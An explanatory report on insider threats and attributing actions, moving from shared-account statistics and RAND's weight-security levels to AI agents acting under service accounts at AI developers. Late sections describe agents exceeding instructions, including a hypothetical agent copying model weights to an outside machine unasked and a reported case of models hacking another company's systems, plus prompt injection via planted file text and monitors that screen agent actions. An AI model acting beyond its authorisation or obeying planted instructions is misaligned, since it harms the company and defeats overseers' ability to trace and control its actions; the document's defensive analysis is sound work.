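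Individual logins do little to detect misuse if nobody follows up the alerts. The FTC also alleged that Uber had overstated how closely it monitored its staff. Uber said publicly in November 2014 that specialists continuously monitored access to riders' and drivers' accounts. According to the complaint, for about six months from August 2015 it monitored only the accounts of a few prominent users, such as its own executives, unless an employee reported a colleague.

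### How often insiders use shared accounts

The United States Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 49 acts of insider sabotage that took place between 1996 and 2002. Their press release, *Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage* (2005), gives the figure people usually quote, that 60% of insiders "compromised computer accounts, created unauthorized backdoor accounts or used shared accounts". A backdoor account is one the insider creates secretly to return later.

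The full report, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study*, does not quite support that sentence. There, 60% is the share of cases in which the insider compromised an account, and shared accounts appear separately:

| Account used in the attack | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Another person's username and password | 33% |
| An unauthorised account that the insider had created | 20% |
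| A group account, such as one for system administrators | 15% |
| A company account | 13% |
| The insider's own username and password | 30% |

Some insiders used more than one kind, so the rows add up to more than 100%. The share who used a shared account of either kind is between 15% and 28%, depending on how much the two rows overlap. Quoting 60% as the rate for shared accounts therefore overstates it by a factor of two to four.

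These percentages are based on small numbers. Fifteen per cent of 49 cases is about seven. Even if the cases had been a random sample, the true share for group accounts could plausibly have been between about 7% and 28%.

In the study, system logs helped to identify 70% of the insiders, their own network addresses 33% and phone records 28%. Usernames helped in only 24% of cases. Just over half the insiders used company equipment, and 56% of those used equipment assigned to another employee, a department or a group. In roughly three cases out of ten, tracing the attack to a computer could therefore have led investigators to someone else.

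The U.S. Secret Service and CERT state that shared and backdoor accounts made some insiders difficult to identify, but they do not say how many. They also report that in 26 cases with enough information, 65% of the organisations had not changed the passwords of shared accounts when an employee left. This matters because 59% of the saboteurs in the study were former employees or contractors.

Later figures do not fill the gap. *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis* (Flynn, Clark and colleagues, 2013) examined 46 sabotage cases from CERT's database. Among cases with a record of which account the insider used, 15% involved a coworker's account. This matches the older figure for group accounts but measures something different, since a coworker's account has one rightful user. The researchers called their results inconclusive because they had too little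 data. Both studies predate many of the cloud logging features that companies now use, so even a precise figure from them might not hold today.

### The cases that never enter the statistics

Studies of this kind include only cases in which someone noticed the harm, identified a culprit and reported it. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) found cases for the *Insider Threat Study* in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and warned that the cases "may or may not be representative". Organisations may not report a case because the damage was small, the evidence was weak or they feared bad publicity. Nine in ten of the insiders in the study faced criminal charges, which is very unlikely to be true of insiders in general.

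In one of the cases studied, a software developer who had lost his job just before Christmas used a former coworker's username and password to deface his old employer's website. He also emailed customers their own passwords. An investigation failed to identify him. About six weeks later he attacked again, resetting every password on the network and altering 4,000 prices. Investigators then identified him, and a court sent him to prison for five months. If he had stopped after the first attack, his case would probably not appear in any study.

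The Vault 7 theft shows that a case can go uninvestigated because no one notices the loss. The CIA task force wrote that the agency might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the material to a foreign state instead of publishing it.

Shared accounts are likely to be underrepresented for this reason, and a simple formula shows by how much. Let *o* be the observed share of solved cases that involved a shared account. Let *r* be the chance that such a case enters the study, divided by the chance for any other case. The true share is then:

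**o / (o + r(1 − o))**

With an observed share of 15%, the result depends heavily on *r*:

| How likely a shared-account case is to enter the study, compared with others | True share |
|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 8% |
| Equally likely | 15% |
| Half as likely | 26% |
| A quarter as likely | 41% |

Nobody has measured *r*. It is probably below one if shared accounts make culprits harder to find. But the shared accounts in the study included system administrators' accounts, which can be used to do serious damage. A company is more likely to call the police about a wrecked network than about a few deleted files. That would raise *r*, so the study may not understate the true share.

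The same selection makes these studies a poor guide to how often a shared account prevents attribution. Investigators had identified nearly everyone in them, as they had Schulte and Sharp, so counting the culprits who used a shared account largely leaves out cases where such an account kept the culprit from being identified.

An organisation could get better evidence by recording every suspicious action, including those it never explains, and the kind of account involved. It could also run exercises in which a manager asks one engineer to copy a harmless file through a shared account, and investigators who don't know whom the manager asked try to identify her. After 20 exercises, the organisation would have a rough estimate of how often investigators identify the right person. The estimate would probably be too high, because an engineer in an exercise has less reason than a thief to delete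 logs or put a colleague's name on her session.

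## Model weights and AI agents at AI developers

The fictional company has one service account for reading checkpoints. A real AI developer runs several kinds of program that handle model weights, and each needs an account that can read the files, write them or both.

### Programs that need the weights

| Workload | What it does with the weights | Why a theft under its account might look normal |
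|---|---|---|
| Training | Saves checkpoints and reloads them after a crash | It reads whole checkpoints at any hour |
| Evaluation | Loads a checkpoint and tests the model | It reads new checkpoints soon after training saves them |
| Conversion | Rewrites the weights in another format, often with fewer bits per weight | It produces complete copies |
| Inference | Keeps the weights in memory while the model answers users | Many servers load the same file when demand rises |
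| Backup | Copies whole files to another site | It sends complete checkpoints elsewhere |

Accounts used by backup and conversion programs are especially useful to a thief, because these programs routinely make complete copies of the weights. Conversion can also shrink the copy. If the 600 GB checkpoint holds 300 billion weights at two bytes each, a four-bit version takes up 150 GB and transfers in two minutes instead of eight. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that models still perform decently at four bits.

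Research is harder to confine to a fixed program. Someone studying how a model works may need to read any weight, change a few and rerun the model dozens of times a day, using newly written code. RAND points out that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives its users full access to the weights. Setting up an account with narrow permissions for each experiment could take longer than the experiment, so a research team can easily end up running everything under one account that can read every checkpoint.

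Researchers may also copy weights to another server for convenience. The original storage bucket's log will record that copy, but not what anyone later does with the file on the other server.

### RAND's recommendations

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Their 2024 report sets out five security levels, from level 1, which protects against amateur hackers, to level 5, which protects against the most capable states. RAND offers the levels as a planning aid, not a formal standard.

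At RAND's level 1, a developer logs which account accessed the weights and when, and forbids people to share accounts. The 03:10 entry would satisfy the logging rule. Sixteen engineers using ckpt-reader would seem to break the ban on sharing, but RAND words the ban in terms of users, each with their own account. A company could argue that ckpt-reader belongs to a program and that the ban therefore doesn't cover it.

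At level 2, anyone who works directly with the weights must use a hardware security key, either every time or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. The developer records these interactions in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. Both measures strengthen the evidence that Alice performed the actions logged under her account. But an unattended training job has nobody present to touch a security key, so its account must authenticate another way. An engineer who can use that account can avoid the key as well.

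RAND brings in dishonest employees only at level 3, where it suggests limits on how many people have each kind of access. Applying the earlier laptop evidence, with its L of 30, shows how far these limits would help to identify someone:

| Kind of access | Most people allowed | Probability for the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code near the weights, with limited output | 100 | 0.23 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 | 0.38 |
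| Making copies of the weights | 20 | 0.61 |

Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Even the strictest limit leaves more people who could be behind a logged action than the sixteen engineers in the 03:10 case.

RAND's rule on copying would help investigators more. At level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and the developer records it. Investigators who found no approval for the 03:10 copy would know that nobody had authorised it. They would still have to work out whether a mistaken setting, a dishonest engineer or an intruder had caused it.

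Another level 3 option slows theft without identifying anyone. Researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server limits how much data they can take out. RAND's example is 1 GB per researcher per month. At that rate, one researcher would need twelve and a half years to remove the 150 GB version of the checkpoint, but someone who could use fifty such accounts would need only three months. RAND therefore suggests a firm limit on the number of accounts with an allowance, and a limit on everyone's combined output, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. The combined limit is safer where people share accounts, because it works even if the company has miscounted who can use them.

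*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models, leaving the 2024 security levels for weights in place. It mainly recommends dividing up information so that fewer people know all of it, because an employee can give away a technique in conversation, which no account log would record.

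### What developers have disclosed

In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI also said it distributed those weights only to Microsoft, its technology partner.

These statements do not specify how many people could read the weights, whether engineers could use the training jobs' service accounts, or whether the logs would record those engineers' names. If both companies held copies of the weights, investigators might also have needed logs from both. The statements are three years old, and the arrangements may have changed since.

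A developer that publishes nothing about its service accounts may still control them well, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. A public list of the accounts that can read the weights would help an intruder, and RAND accepts that AI companies cannot responsibly disclose everything about their security.

Independent evaluators could test whether an AI developer can trace logged actions to a person. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees' access. If the company agreed, an evaluator could pick 20 logged checkpoint reads under different accounts, ask it to identify the person behind each one, and publish only how many the company identified correctly.

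### When an engineer acts through an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with limited human supervision. Suppose Alice tells an agent at 02:40, "Run 8841 has stalled. Find out why and get it going again." The agent reads the error messages and changes a setting. At 03:10 it copies the checkpoint to an outside machine to test a repair.

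If the agent works under ckpt-reader, the log entry contains neither Alice's name nor her instruction. Investigators can look up who wrote and approved a command in ordinary pipeline code, but nobody wrote this copy command in advance, because the agent produced it that night.

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. If each decision produced one log entry and all the agents shared one account, investigators could not match entries to engineers by time. The figures do not show which accounts Anthropic's agents use.

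Anthropic checks the agents' actions before and after they happen, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automatic monitor examines every action beforehand, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person.

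These checks can stop a harmful action no matter who asked for it. They may also help with attribution, because a transcript of an agent's work would normally include the instruction the agent was given. Investigators would need a way to find the right transcript, such as a task number that appears in both the transcript and the storage log.

An instruction may still explain little about a particular action. Anthropic classes 26% of its AI research and development as work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. An engineer who makes such a request does not choose most of the steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that agents can also delegate hours of work to other agents, so the agent that copies a file may never have received an instruction from a person.

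### Three ways to give an agent access

If the agent uses the engineer Alice's own credentials, the log entry for the copy contains her name. This is easy to set up, but the agent has all her permissions, as a training job run under her login would. Investigators also cannot tell from her name whether she typed a command or the agent produced it, so they can no longer assume that she chose what her account did.

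If every agent logs in through one shared account, such as research-agent, investigators can tell agents' actions from people's, as long as no person can use that account. They cannot tell which agent acted, or for whom.

The shared account can also give people access they should not have. If Ben is not allowed to read checkpoints but the research-agent account is, he can ask an agent to read one for him. The storage service will allow it because the request comes from an account with permission.

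**A separate identity with the engineer recorded beside it.** Each agent has its own account, and the system records the person it is working for. The log entry might look like this fictional one:

```
account:      agent-5512
acting for:   alice
task:         t-20417
started by:   agent-5498
operation:    copy step-90000
```

Investigators can see that Alice's task led to the copy and that agent-5498 started the agent that made it. They can use the task number to find her instruction. The company can also require both the person and the agent to have permission, so that Ben can't use an agent to read a checkpoint he isn't allowed to read himself.

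The platform that starts the agents should take Alice's name from her login. If the agent supplied the name, someone could change it through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, they could add a line to a file instructing the agent to record its work under Ben's name.

| | Engineer's credentials | Shared agent account | Separate identity with engineer recorded |
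|---|---|---|---|
| Names in the log | alice | research-agent | agent-5512 and alice |
| Can investigators tell Alice's own actions from the agent's? | No | Yes, if people cannot use the account | Yes |
| What the agent can reach | Everything Alice can | Everything any agent needs | Only what both may reach, if the company sets this rule |
| When Alice leaves | The agent loses access | The agent keeps access | Her tasks stop, if the platform checks her status |

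A separate identity for each agent task gives investigators the best evidence. But if 30,000 agents were always running and each task took an hour, the company would create 720,000 identities a day, too many for any owner to review one by one. The company could instead name an accountable owner for each type of agent, and delete each identity when its task ends while keeping the record of whom the agent acted for.

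### Proposals for agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for a NIST project on these problems. The plan is to link each agent to a specific user, link each action to the agent that took it, and keep track of the prompts and data the agent received. In the case of the 03:10 copy, a company that recorded only the agent's identity would know that agent-5512 made it but not that Alice had started the task. If the company also recorded her name but not the prompt, it would not know what she had asked for.

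Their paper is a draft written to get advice, so much of it consists of questions. They ask how to achieve non-repudiation for agents' actions and "binding back to human authorization", whether an agent's identity should last only for one task, and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. For the stalled run, Alice might not know whether the agent will need to read one checkpoint or ten. The company could give the agent access to one and require it to request any others.

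NIST would mostly apply existing standards to AI agents. Booth and colleagues list OAuth for granting access, SPIFFE for giving running programs identities that other systems can verify, and SCIM for creating and removing identities across many systems. These could show which agent acted and what it was allowed to do. The company would still have to store the instruction given to the agent and link it to the log.

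The first stage of the project would cover agents inside organisations, which have more control over those agents. It would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help identify an intruder's agent.

The comment period closed on 2 April 2026. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo is due to discuss the next steps at a conference on 10 November 2026.

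There are other ways to record both the agent and the person. OAuth's "act" claim is part of a published standard, and AWS already offers its onBehalfOf field. The *AIP* protocol and the drafts by Prasad and colleagues and by McGuinness are still proposals.

### Whom to name when an agent exceeds its instructions

Agents sometimes exceed what people have authorised. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked into another company's systems. If the agent that copied the checkpoint had also gone beyond Alice's instruction, the company could name Alice, the agent's owner or the agent itself.

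The case for naming Alice is that she started the task and was supposed to supervise it. If engineers never had to answer for their agents, they would have little reason to write careful instructions or check the results. A dishonest engineer could also steal a checkpoint through an agent and blame the agent.

But Alice asked for a repair. If nothing in her instruction or her training suggested that the agent might send a checkpoint outside the company, it would be misleading to call her the person who copied it. She may also have had no practical way to stop the copying, because an engineer who supervises thirty agents cannot read every command before it runs.

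As the agent's owner, Carol should answer for its permissions but not for the copy, just as she would if she owned a service account. She should explain why an agent meant to repair jobs was able to send files to an outside machine.

Naming the agent describes what happened most accurately, and the engineers who maintain it need to know which version and settings to correct. But the company cannot discipline an agent or ask it to compensate anyone. If the report named only the agent, nobody would be accountable for its permissions or supervision.

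The best record lists all three with their roles: agent-5512 made the copy, Alice requested the task and Carol owned the agent. Alice should answer for what she requested and for any steps she should reasonably have expected. If she had written "use any machine you can find", the outside copy would be largely her responsibility. If a second engineer had approved the copy at the agent's request, the record should include that engineer too. The approval would be weaker evidence of a real decision if the agent had requested 200 other approvals that day.

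When an AI agent copies a checkpoint to a strange destination, investigators should be slow to conclude that the person who requested the task is a thief. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agent tasks a day, and in one task in a million the agent makes such a copy without being asked. That would produce about 11 unrequested copies a year. If an engineer also used an agent to steal a checkpoint once a year, only about one in twelve of the copies would be a theft.

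Reading the stored instruction would settle many of these cases, but a careful thief could write a harmless instruction and put the destination in a file the agent would read. Investigators therefore need to know which files the agent used and who last changed them. If Ben had edited the file, he might have caused the copy without instructing the agent, and Alice might know nothing about it.

They can also repeat the task in an isolated copy of the system, with the same agent, instruction and files. If the agent copies the checkpoint in 90 of 100 attempts, something in the instruction or the files probably caused it, and the investigators should question whoever wrote them. If it does so only once, it becomes more likely that the agent copied the checkpoint without being asked to. The test works only if the company kept the version of the agent, its settings and the files from that night.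 Small changes can also alter how an AI model responds, so the result would be weaker evidence if the isolated system did not closely match the original.
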